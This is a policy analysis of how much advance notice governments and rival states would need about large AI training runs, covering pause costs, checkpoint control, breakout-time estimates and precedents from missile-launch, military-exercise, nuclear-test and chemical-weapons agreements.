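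The EU's AI Act lets the Commission take a model off the market but does not explicitly let it stop training. The Commission could still try to stop a run by demanding that the developer reduce a serious risk.

### How to pause a run

Pausing is technically easy because hardware failures already force developers to stop often and resume from checkpoints. To obey an order, the developer saves a full checkpoint, ends the job and frees the chips. If it has to stop without saving and its last checkpoint is half an hour old, it loses computation worth $75,000 to $150,000. It can later resume from the saved state with practically no effect on the model. In post-training, the developer may also lose the model's unfinished attempts at tasks, but this loss is minor.

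The same checkpoint makes the order easy to break. At 10 gigabits per second, a developer could copy the full 14 terabytes to another data centre in about three hours. A run that stopped on day 47 would need another 43 days on the original cluster but only about four on a million chips. A regulator therefore has to control the checkpoint as well as the cluster. The developer could encrypt the file and split the key with the regulator, so that neither could open it alone. Inspectors could also check for other copies, but because a copy is just a file, they would have trouble proving that none remained.

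How the regulator words the order affects both its cost and how easily inspectors can check it. If all the chips have to stand idle, a power meter will show within minutes whether the developer has obeyed. If the order forbids only the run, the developer can still use the chips to serve customers. Power use will then look much the same as before, so inspectors will need job records or access to the machines.

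| Length of the pause | Reference cluster idle | Chips recover 80% of their value on other work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $11 million to $22 million | $2 million to $4 million |
| 45 days | $162 million to $324 million | $32 million to $65 million |
| 135 days | $486 million to $972 million | $97 million to $194 million |

A provisional order and one final order could together last at most 135 days. If the chips sat idle for that long, the pause would cost one and a half times as much as all of pre-training. These figures exclude the cost of a later release. A 45-day pause would move the release from day 180 to day 225.

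Officials will hesitate to order a pause because a mistaken one can be so expensive, and their hesitation adds to the response time. Short holds would help. If a regulator could stop a run for three days after one bad test result, a false alarm would cost at most $22 million, and the run would make no progress while experts repeated the test. Only the steps leading up to the hold would then have to be finished before the run ended. On a million chips, a bad result on day 3 and a hold two days later would stop the nine-day run with 56% of the training done, whereas the ordinary 30-day response would finish after the run had ended. Repeated holds would need a strict limit, because the regulator could otherwise use them to block a run that it had no legal grounds to stop.

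## How much warning a rival state needs

A regulator with enough notice can order a developer to stop, but a rival state has no such power over a company in another country. The value of a warning to the rival depends on what it can do in the time available, so the halting formula needs a separate response time for each option. In the examples below, the developer is American and the rival is China, though a treaty would also have to work with the roles reversed.

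The rival's deadline is usually the day the developer finishes the model, because the developer can use and copy it from then on. For the reference run, that is day 150. On a million chips, it would be about day 15 if post-training also became ten times faster.

### What a rival could do, and how fast

A rival can ask about a run on the day it hears of it, but checking the answer takes longer. Heinonen (2015), in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, estimated that nuclear inspectors would need perhaps two weeks to catch Iran breaking an agreement openly, and at least three months if Iran hid the breach, because they would have to analyse two rounds of samples. According to Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb*, American agencies could also take months to become confident enough in their own intelligence to present the president with a case for action.

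Negotiation takes longer still. Iran and six powers signed an interim deal in November 2013 and took another 20 months to reach the full deal, in July 2015. Sanctions are similarly slow. The European Union's oil embargo on Iran took full effect in July 2012, almost 17 months before the interim deal, and sanctions were only one reason Iran signed.

Stronger defences can be ready sooner. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then usually allows 30 more for users to install the fix. So four months is a fair guess for a first round of repairs, although old equipment can stay vulnerable for years.

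A rival could also train its own model. If it has 100,000 idle chips and a finished design, it needs about two weeks to prepare and 150 days to train. If it starts from a budget decision, it needs 330 days. If it lacks the chips, the best case is probably to match xAI, which said it built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days in 2024, with 100,000 Nvidia chips in an existing factory building. A Chinese company would have to get such chips despite American export controls.

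Military force is a rival state's fastest option. Crisis Group wrote during the Iran talks that the United States could launch air strikes within days because its forces were already in the region. Covert sabotage can take years to prepare.

For each of these times, the table shows the latest day a notice would still be useful, counting from the start of training. Negative numbers are days before the start.

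| Option | Rough time | Latest useful notice, 100,000 chips | Latest useful notice, 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air strikes, with forces in place | 7 days | day 143 | day 8 |
| Inquiry into a concealed breach | 90 days | day 60 | day −75 |
| First round of stronger defences | 120 days | day 30 | day −105 |
| Own run, chips and design ready | 164 days | day −14 | day −149 |
| New cluster, then own run | 272 days | day −122 | day −257 |
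| Own run from a budget decision | 330 days | day −180 | day −315 |
| Sanctions | 510 days | day −360 | day −495 |
| Full negotiation | 600 days | day −450 | day −585 |

These analogies are rough, and two governments that already had a treaty could settle a question about one run much faster than the Iran talks suggest. The order of the options is more reliable than the numbers. With 30 days of lead time before the million-chip run, a rival could ask questions or attack, but it could complete few of the options between those two.

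### Daley's agreement to declare large runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let the other monitor it. AI companies, cloud providers and cluster operators would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access if they didn't match.

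The bargain is weaker than a cap on AI capabilities, since both countries can keep training larger models. Daley thinks it could suit both, but only if they expect development to continue and neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. An emergency effort to catch up after a surprise must also cost more than a country gains by hiding its runs.

If a large lead could become permanent, the country in front has a reason to refuse. Suppose that a lasting advantage is worth *V* to it, and that giving notice lowers its chance of getting that advantage by *δ*. It should join only if

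value of the rival's notices + savings from fewer surprises > δ × V

If *V* is $10 trillion and *δ* is one percentage point, the right-hand side is $100 billion, over 150 times the cost of the reference run's pre-training. The leader also gets less in return, because a rival's notice often describes a model that the leader's own companies can already match. A country that is behind would gladly sign the same agreement. Daley assumes that some terms would be acceptable to both countries but doesn't try to show this.

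The agreement would also reveal more than the runs themselves. Even limited records, combined with satellite images and data on power use, could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country can mobilise its chips. Fearing this, each side shares less, so the other has more doubt about its compliance and demands more access. Better AI analysis helps inspectors find cheating but also helps them spy, so Daley expects it could make agreement harder.

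The other weakness is that the secretariat may detect an undeclared run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. Daley calls such a discovery "information, not a warning," and therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance, such as stricter inspections or suspended market access.

Some verification could begin soon. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to make sure none leave. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes an approach in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training, and a cloud provider would check the notice before supplying the chips. That check wouldn't work for a company that owns its cluster. The board reports that expert estimates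 of when verification built into the chips will be ready range from two years away to never.

### Timely warning in nuclear inspections

Since the 1970s, nuclear inspectors have had to decide how early a warning must come. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert material from civilian use to weapons. It starts from conversion time, the time a country would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates assume that the country has already built the factories, tested the process and made all the non-nuclear parts. They leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb.

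| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or chemical compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The goals in the last column set how often inspectors should visit countries where the IAEA hadn't ruled out undeclared material. They come from an earlier edition of the agency's glossary. According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), an advisory group proposed the underlying values in 1977 as provisional guidelines, and inspections were less frequent than the goals because the agency lacked money and member states resisted.

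Cochran checked the shortest conversion time, 7 to 10 days, against history. It is plausible, because workers at Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945. At that speed, a country could finish its bomb parts about three weeks before the inspectors were due to notice. Even detection within ten days would leave no time for diplomatic pressure, or for the agency to report to the UN Security Council.

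The time left to respond is

time to respond = conversion time − detection time

which is zero or less whenever detection takes as long as conversion. A rule that requires notice of a training run by the day it ends has the same flaw. The nuclear goals can still deter a country that fears exposure, but they were never short enough to leave others much time to step in.

### The one-year breakout time

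In the 2015 deal with Iran, negotiators started from the response they wanted to make possible. Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Heinonen puts that amount at about 27 kilograms, and the work of enriching it from natural uranium at about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Each of Iran's basic centrifuges did 0.75 to 1 unit a year, so

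breakout time in years = 5,000 / (centrifuges × units per centrifuge per year)

Iran was running about 9,000 centrifuges in early 2015, which gives a breakout time of almost seven months at the higher rate. Its stock of partly enriched uranium cut this to about three months, because much of the enrichment was already done. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, the final deal allowed 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment and 300 kilograms of partly enriched uranium gas, which raised the breakout time to over a year. The formula gives 12 to 16 months before allowing for the small stock, so the limits fit the target well.

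*What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) traces the choice of a year to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, a former White House adviser, who said a year would be more than enough time to destroy the facility. Within months the one-year target was official policy, often presented without any mention of force. Chin and Lincy argue that new sanctions couldn't work within a year, so the target depended on a military threat whether or not its supporters admitted it.

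The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* recounts that supporters of the Iran deal saw its 12 months of warning as time for an international response. Critics objected that the deal achieved only a year. Crisis Group thought that 6, 12 or 24 months made little practical difference, because air strikes would take only days. A year was too short for sanctions, however. Whether a warning is long enough depends on the response a government has in mind, and the governments negotiating with Iran never agreed on one.

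### Can anyone calculate a breakout time for AI?

The computation is easy. At 40% utilisation, an H100-class chip performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so

breakout time in years = FLOP needed / (chips × 1.25 × 10^22)

A country with 100,000 unmonitored chips could complete the reference run's pre-training in about three months. To extend that to a year, a treaty would have to limit the country to about 25,000 unmonitored chips.

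But nobody knows how many FLOP to put in the formula, because there is no agreed amount of computation at which a model gives a country a decisive advantage. The nuclear figure depends on how much uranium a bomb needs, and even that is disputed. Cochran's organisation argued that the IAEA's amounts for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too high. The computation needed for AI also shrinks as algorithms improve. If they keep becoming three times as efficient each year, the limit of 25,000 chips would have to fall to about 8,000 after a year to give the same protection.

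A country that already has a suitable base model can skip pre-training and needs only the 60 days of post-training, much as Iran's stock of partly enriched uranium would shorten its path to a bomb. Inspectors enforcing a treaty can weigh uranium, but they can easily miss a saved model because it is just a file. A country also needs more uranium for each additional bomb, whereas it can run as many copies of one finished model as its chips allow.

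It would therefore be reasonable to use an AI breakout time to decide how many unmonitored chips a treaty should allow, but using it to predict when a country will become dangerous would be close to guessing.

### What happens after detection

The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in a RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960), that the risk of detection deters a country only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. In a 1961 article, he asked what a country would do once it had caught another one cheating. He doubted that world opinion would do much, because people forget quickly, and expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on reckless ones (Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

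His main distinction was between restoring the balance and punishing the cheat. If the injured country only catches up to where it would have been without the treaty, the cheat risks nothing by trying. To deter cheating, the injured country must be ready to do more than catch up, which means paying for a larger military effort and risking a faster arms race.

Let *G* be what a country gains from a secret run and *P* the penalty if others catch it. Suppose that they catch it during training with probability *q*, in which case it loses the model, and otherwise never. Cheating doesn't pay if

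q × P > (1 − q) × G

If *q* is 80%, the penalty has to exceed a quarter of *G*. If the others always catch the run but only after the developer has copied the model, the cheater keeps *G*, so the penalty has to exceed *G* itself. Early detection therefore makes a modest penalty sufficient, but with no penalty, cheating is still worth trying even when detection is very likely.

For a country that is behind in AI, even restoring the balance is difficult. It can't start a matching run without the chips, and a trade penalty may hurt it as much as the country it punishes. Other countries may not help, either. Roberts found that states rarely join in enforcing a treaty when the violation doesn't threaten them, and that allies often doubt American evidence. A treaty body that both sides trust could help resolve doubts about the evidence, but it couldn't make other countries willing to act.

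### Thirty, 90 or 180 days against a seven-month gap

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. On hacking, the British government's AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry estimates a gap of six to seven months for a newer Chinese model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months as export controls and limits on copying American models take effect.

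Other measures make the gap look smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that the best American and Chinese models differ by 2.7% in Stanford's AI Index. That can be consistent with a gap of months, since a small difference in scores can take months to close. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that companies release models only every few weeks or months, so the estimated gap is too long if a model is compared with the next stronger one and too short if it is compared with the next weaker one. That error alone could be larger than a 30-day notice. All these figures also cover only released models, and American companies have stronger ones in testing.

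Whether notice would help China train a matching model depends mostly on its supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Suppose a Chinese company has 10,000 H100-class chips, a tenth of the reference cluster, and needs two weeks to prepare and 60 days for post-training. The company could complete the following share of the reference run's pre-training computation by the day the American model is finished.

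| Notice before the start | If the American run uses 100,000 chips | If it uses 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12% | none |
| 90 days | 18% | 3% |
| 180 days | 28% | 13% |

Even 180 days' notice wouldn't let this company catch up by itself. If the Chinese government gathered 100,000 chips from several companies within the two weeks, 30 days' notice would be enough for a run as large as the slower American one. But a country that can do that could also have started earlier, so the notice would mainly give it a reason to act. The resulting model would probably still be weaker if American companies have better methods.

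Notice of a planned run also doesn't help China with distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, because distillation requires access to a working model. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese companies can do with their own chips, staff and data from what they gain through distillation, smuggled chips and spying. They ask what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. A 180-day waiting period could use up most of a seven-month lead if Chinese progress continued at full speed, but less if much of that progress depends on new American models.

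Thirty days' warning would change China's position very little, though China could use the time to ask questions and, against the slower run, to repair its defences. If the American run uses a million chips, 90 days isn't quite enough for those repairs, but 180 days is. China's supply of chips affects its position in the race far more than whether it hears one month or six months ahead.

### Whether early notice calms or provokes

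Early notice can prevent a government from assuming the worst. If China sees a huge new American cluster drawing full power, it can't tell whether the chips are serving customers or training a model meant to give the United States a permanent lead. If the United States declared the run's size and purpose, and China had some way to check them, China would be less likely to start an emergency programme. States already announce missile launches and military exercises for similar reasons. There is also evidence that worst-case assumptions are often wrong. Crisis Group noted that for four years Iran had been less than six months from having enough uranium for a bomb, but had not rushed to produce it.

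A frightened rival can also learn from the same notice how long it has to act. An attack could delay the model if it comes before the developer finishes, but may achieve nothing afterwards if copies exist elsewhere. A rival that expects to fall behind permanently therefore has a reason to strike before day 150, and an early notice gives it more time to prepare. The developer may fear an attack and rush to finish. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites one day after the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and the United States joined in nine days later. Israel had planned the attack for much longer, so the declaration didn't cause it, but the declaration didn't give diplomats more time either.

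In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on the threat of sabotage. They argue that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project, and that fear of this restrains everyone. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that protect secrets. On this view, notice of a training run is useful because it lets a rival tell an ordinary run from one it would attack.

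Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work so reliably. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that sabotage is much less certain than nuclear retaliation, because the victim can rebuild and the attacker may not know what to hit or when. David Abecassis of MIRI warned that if AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly, rivals might notice too late to respond. Analysts at RAND worried that attacks on a great power's data centres could lead to war. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence can work without precise red lines.

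Earlier reports could partly answer Abecassis's objection but not the other two, and the extra warning could make an attack more tempting by improving its chance of success. The outcome probably depends on how decisive the rival believes the run will be. Routine notices of ordinary runs should calm both sides, particularly if each can check a few of them. Notice of a run that the rival expects to end the race is dangerous, but hiding that run would also be risky, because the rival might discover it halfway through and have only days to decide what to do.

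## Notice periods in arms control

Governments agreed to warn each other about missile launches, military exercises, nuclear tests and chemical production long before anyone proposed notice of AI training runs. The agreed notice periods range from 24 hours for a missile launch to more than a year for the largest exercises. The length depends mostly on what the recipient planned to do with the warning.

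### A day's notice of a missile launch

When a radar crew detects a long-range missile, its government has minutes to decide whether the launch is a test or an attack. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce launches that would go beyond their own territory toward the other country. Under a 1972 agreement they also had to warn ships and aircraft, but they didn't have to disclose that the hazard was a missile.

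The *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (U.S. Department of State), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on May 31, 1988, requires at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice must give the date, the launch area and the impact area. The agreement's stated aim is to reduce the risk of nuclear war through "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident". A day is long enough because the recipient only has to pass the message to the people watching for missiles, and doesn't have to inspect or approve anything.

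A notice has to reach the people who need it. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews.

Under the 1988 agreement, a launch notice stays valid for four days, and a country doesn't have to send another if it postpones the launch within that time or cancels it. For a launch from a submarine, the notice can name just a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which is enough to recognise the missile but not to find the submarine. Similar terms could work for a notice meant only to stop a rival from misreading a busy data centre. The government could give the training run's start date, rough size and region without revealing anything about the model's design.

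Compliance has been good. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) found no reported disruption since 1988, although most of the information about compliance is confidential. Russia says it kept sending notices after it stopped implementing the New START arms treaty in 2023. It also notified the United States before it fired an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in 2024. That notice reduced the risk that Washington would misread the launch, but it did not prevent the strike.

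In 2000 the United States and Russia signed a more ambitious memorandum, which would have required notice between 24 hours and 30 days before a launch window opened and a second report within 48 hours after the launch. The 30-day limit would have stopped either side from filing notices before its plans were firm. The two countries never put the memorandum into practice, because they disagreed about missile defence and about who would bear the costs and legal liability for a related data centre.

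### Notice without a deadline

The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary code from 2002, extends launch notices to 145 countries and to space rockets. According to the text in nonproliferation.eu's *Key documents about the HCoC*, members announce the type of rocket and the launch window, area and direction. The code sets no minimum notice period and, according to SIPRI, a Swedish arms control research institute, has no way to verify the notices.

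Compliance has been patchy. Russia began sending notices in 2004 but stopped in 2008, partly because the United States wasn't sending any. The United States started in 2010. In 2021 the members were still calling for more timely notices, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *20th regular meeting of the subscribing states* (2021).

China has never joined the code. On July 6, 2026, it fired a missile from a submarine into the Pacific. An American official said that the countries China had warned received "only two hours' notice at best" (*US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean*, 2026). A Chinese diplomat replied that China had given advance notice and acted responsibly. Both statements can be true, because China had no agreed deadline. In August, the U.S. and 40 other governments asked every country to give at least 24 hours' notice (*Joint Statement on Notifications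 of Ballistic Missile Launches*, 2026). China called the statement political and said that its earlier voluntary notices didn't bind it, according to nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). A rule for training runs that requires only "timely" notice would allow the same dispute.

A 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan requires 72 hours' notice before a five-day launch window. But it doesn't cover cruise missiles, and in March 2022 India accidentally fired one that travelled more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan, causing one of the most serious recent crises between the two countries. Alberque and colleagues report that India didn't use its hotlines to warn Pakistan and acknowledged the accident only 48 hours later.

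### From 21 to 42 days for military exercises

An army can use an exercise to hide preparations for an attack. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 countries promised to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. A country that arranged a manoeuvre less than 21 days ahead had to give notice as early as it could. Inviting foreign observers was voluntary.

The Stockholm Document of 1986 doubled the notice period to 42 days and made observers compulsory at larger exercises. The Vienna Documents, which began in 1990, kept that period and tightened other rules. The table uses the Stockholm text in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* and the 1999 Vienna text from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE, 2005).

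| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Troops that trigger a notice | more than 25,000 | 13,000 | 9,000 |
| Foreign observers | optional | required from 17,000 troops | required from 13,000 troops |
| Calendar of next year's exercises | none | due by November 15 | due by November 15 |
| Largest exercises | no special rule | over 40,000 troops only if in the calendar; over 75,000 only if announced a year earlier still | over 40,000 troops at most once in three years |

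The need to invite observers probably explains much of the increase in notice from 21 to 42 days. Under the Stockholm rules, the host sends invitations with the notice and other countries have 21 days to reply, which leaves another 21 to organise the visit. But the document gives no reason for choosing 42 days, and NATO had asked for 45, so bargaining played some part.

The Stockholm rules also required more notice of larger exercises. A country had to announce an exercise of 13,000 troops six weeks ahead, but one of more than 75,000 at least 13 months ahead. It didn't have to give an exact date that early, only a 14-day period in which the exercise would start. Letting an AI developer report a range of start dates would work the same way.

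Governments used these rights. In August 1987 American inspectors visited a Soviet exercise near Minsk, in the first inspection under the Stockholm Document. No country could veto another's exercise, so a notice could lead only to a visit, a question or a complaint.

Inspections were much faster than notices. A country that doubted another's compliance could request an inspection, and the other country had to answer within 24 hours. The requesting country's inspectors could enter within 36 hours of the request and then spend up to 48 hours in the area. The inspected country could not refuse or delay an inspection by disputing the reasons for it, but it had to accept only three inspections a year.

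These terms would make inspection possible even during a very short training run. If a rival requested an inspection on day 1 of the nine-day run on a million chips, its inspectors could be in the country by the middle of day 2 and finished by about day 5. If a country had 60 large runs a year, three inspections would cover only one in 20, so the rival would have to choose carefully which runs to inspect.

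### The exemption for snap exercises

The Stockholm and Vienna rules don't require six weeks' notice for exercises that commanders call without warning their own troops. Armies use these exercises to test how quickly their forces can respond, and telling foreign governments that far ahead would probably spoil the surprise. A country reports such an exercise only when it begins, and doesn't have to invite observers unless it lasts more than 72 hours.

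In the 2010s this exception became a serious weakness, because neighbouring countries could get the least warning of the exercises that worried them most. Russia called a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops in February 2014, just as its forces were seizing Crimea. By late 2020, both Western and Russian forces were increasingly holding snap exercises near borders, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*.

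The text is also unclear about how far the exemption goes. The Vienna limit of one very large exercise in three years applies to activities "subject to prior notification". A government could argue that a snap exercise isn't such an activity and is therefore exempt from the size limits as well as from the six weeks' notice.

Countries could also avoid observers by understating their troop numbers. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017, 300 below the observer threshold, while Western governments suspected far more were taking part. *Vienna Document* also recounts that on February 10, 2022, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Belarus for the number of troops and weapons in a joint exercise with Russia. Russia's ambassador said the forces were below the limit for notice. Two weeks later, Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus.

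The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) described a proposal to lower the thresholds above which states must give notice of military exercises. Lower thresholds would have required notice of more planned exercises, but snap exercises would still have been exempt.

A similar exemption for training runs would be even more damaging. A developer could claim that a new result had led it to start a run without planning, and the claim would be hard to disprove. If the developer could then wait 72 hours before admitting observers, a cluster of a million chips would have performed about 10^26 FLOP by the time they arrived. A regulator could allow shorter notice for urgent runs, as the Helsinki rules did for manoeuvres, but require some notice before the start and limit how often a developer may use the exception.

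### Measuring a nuclear test

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited the size of American and Soviet underground nuclear explosions. Seismographs could detect large tests, but the two governments disagreed about how accurately the instruments could measure an explosion's size. A new protocol in 1990 let each country bring its own equipment to some of the other's tests.

In one method, visiting experts placed a cable in the ground close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the speed of the crushing showed how powerful the explosion was. Before the test, the experts needed information about the site and time to bring in and bury their equipment. The protocol therefore required much longer notice than the exercise rules did. If notice had come too late, the experts couldn't have made the measurement afterward, because it lasts only a fraction of a second.

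There is little evidence about compliance because both countries soon stopped testing. Before the United States stopped, experts from Moscow did take measurements at the Nevada test site. They could check for themselves whether tests stayed within the limit, but the protocol gave them no power to halt a properly announced test.

Some ways of verifying training runs would also need equipment on site. Baker and colleagues describe devices that record the traffic between chips, though none is ready yet. The reference cluster has about 12,500 servers if each holds eight chips. If 50 technicians could each fit devices to five servers a day, then

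installation time = 12,500 / (50 × 5) = 50 days

The same team would need 500 days to inspect a million chips. So if inspectors could start only after receiving notice of a run, the largest clusters, which can finish a run fastest, would need the longest notice.

But an explosion destroys the cable, whereas equipment in a data centre can stay in place for the next run. Inspectors could install the equipment while the developer builds the cluster, and would then need only enough notice of each run to know which activity to check. This is another reason to require separate filings for the cluster and the run.

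### Three reports for the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, but many chemicals that could go into them also have peaceful uses. Companies may keep making these chemicals as long as their governments declare the activity to an international organisation. For the most closely monitored chemicals, governments submit a forecast before each year begins, give short notice of any extra activity planned later, and report what happened after the year ends.

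Each report makes the others more useful, so no single report has to be both early and exact. Forecasts let inspectors plan their work, and notices of additions mean they don't have to rely on a list that is months out of date. The final figures then let them check whether the plants did what their governments had said they would.

Governments have sometimes filed late, and the United States was years late with its first industrial declarations. Still, inspectors regularly use the reports to choose which plants to visit. The reports are less useful when a government hides an activity. Members can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but none seems ever to have done so.

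The same three reports could work for AI, although training plans change much faster than chemical production. Suppose that a rule borrowed the November 15 deadline from the exercise calendars and that developers decide on each run 180 days ahead. The forecast would include only runs that start by May 14 of the following year. If start dates fall evenly across the year,

share of runs in the forecast = 134 / 365 ≈ 37%

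The other 63% would need a separate notice. A company with four such runs a year would file a forecast, two or three notices of added runs, and a final report. That is about as many filings as under the proposed American rule, which required quarterly reports, but most of the notices would concern actual decisions.

An annual final report would be too slow. If the reference run began on March 1, the developer would finish the model on July 29 and release it on August 28. A report after the end of the year would come at least five months after the model was complete. Requiring a final report on each run would make more sense for AI.

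### The slowest step

These agreements suggest a simple rule. The notice has to come early enough for the recipient to finish the slowest step in its response.

| Activity | Minimum notice | Slowest step for the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missile launch, 1988 | 24 hours | getting the message to the radar crews |
| Indian or Pakistani missile test, 2005 | 72 hours before the window | passing the message from diplomats to the armed forces |
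| Large European exercise, 1986 | 42 days | choosing and sending observers |
| Nuclear test with on-site measurement, 1990 | much longer than for exercises | installing the equipment |

The right-hand column is an inference, because most of the texts don't explain their numbers. The rule also fails in some cases. American and Soviet negotiators agreed in 1989 to give 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year, although observers had no role in it. In talks on a nuclear test ban in 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither figure came from a technical expert and both reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept. The time needed to respond is the minimum useful notice, but whether an agreement provides that much often depends on politics.

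The sender's plans set a limit in the other direction. A useful period has to satisfy

time the recipient needs ≤ notice ≤ time for which the plan is reliable

Armies can satisfy both conditions because they plan large exercises a year or more ahead. In the reference run, a 42-day notice would come just as the small trial runs begin. The developer would not have settled the design yet, so the notice would have to leave some details open. A one-day notice could be almost exact, but it would be useful only to a recipient that wanted to know about the run and didn't need time to act.

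The American waiting periods for mergers and new drugs also allow time for the recipient's work, whereas the nuclear inspectors' detection goals left little.

### How training runs differ

Countries can often tell when a missile notice is missing, because early-warning satellites detect the launch and they can check it against the notices they received. They can also detect large exercises, which move thousands of vehicles, and nuclear explosions, which shake the ground. Because this evidence doesn't depend on the notices, a government that fails to give notice risks exposure within hours or days.

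With training runs, outsiders can see the data centre but not what its chips are doing. Daley calls a large run "a reasonably visible industrial event" because it needs chips, power and coordination. Scher and colleagues add that the chips are expensive and specialised, and that a frontier run needs thousands of them. Both are stronger arguments that outsiders could find a cluster than that they could find a run.

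Daley compares AI clusters with missile silos and fermenters. Missile silos stay in one place and have one purpose, which makes them relatively easy to monitor. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, so inspectors have to look inside a working business. A training cluster is as visible as a silo but, like a fermenter, has many possible uses, so a rival that wants to confirm a notice of training will usually need some access to the site or its records.

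The other main difference is that an AI developer can finish a training run in a tenth of the time by using ten times as many chips, whereas an army can't shorten a large exercise this way by sending more soldiers. Extra troops would also make the exercise easier to see and, under the Stockholm rules, could require much earlier notice. Extra chips would not change a notice period that depends only on FLOP.

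A rule could copy the Stockholm approach by requiring earlier notice for larger clusters. If a regulator needs 30 days to respond and must act before pre-training ends, the minimum lead time for a run the size of the reference run is

lead time in days = 30 − 9,000,000 / number of chips

or zero if the result is negative. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of up to 300,000 chips would need no notice before the start. The minimum is 12 days for 500,000 chips, 21 days for a million and 24 days for 1.5 million. Developers would have to declare the largest number of chips they might use.

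Location is easier to deal with. Under the Stockholm and Vienna rules, the country where an exercise takes place has to give notice even if none of its own troops take part. Other countries involved must also give notice if their own forces are large enough to require it. Under the same rule, if an American company trained a model in a data centre abroad, the host government would have to give notice, and the United States might have to as well. If both did, a rival could compare their accounts of the run.
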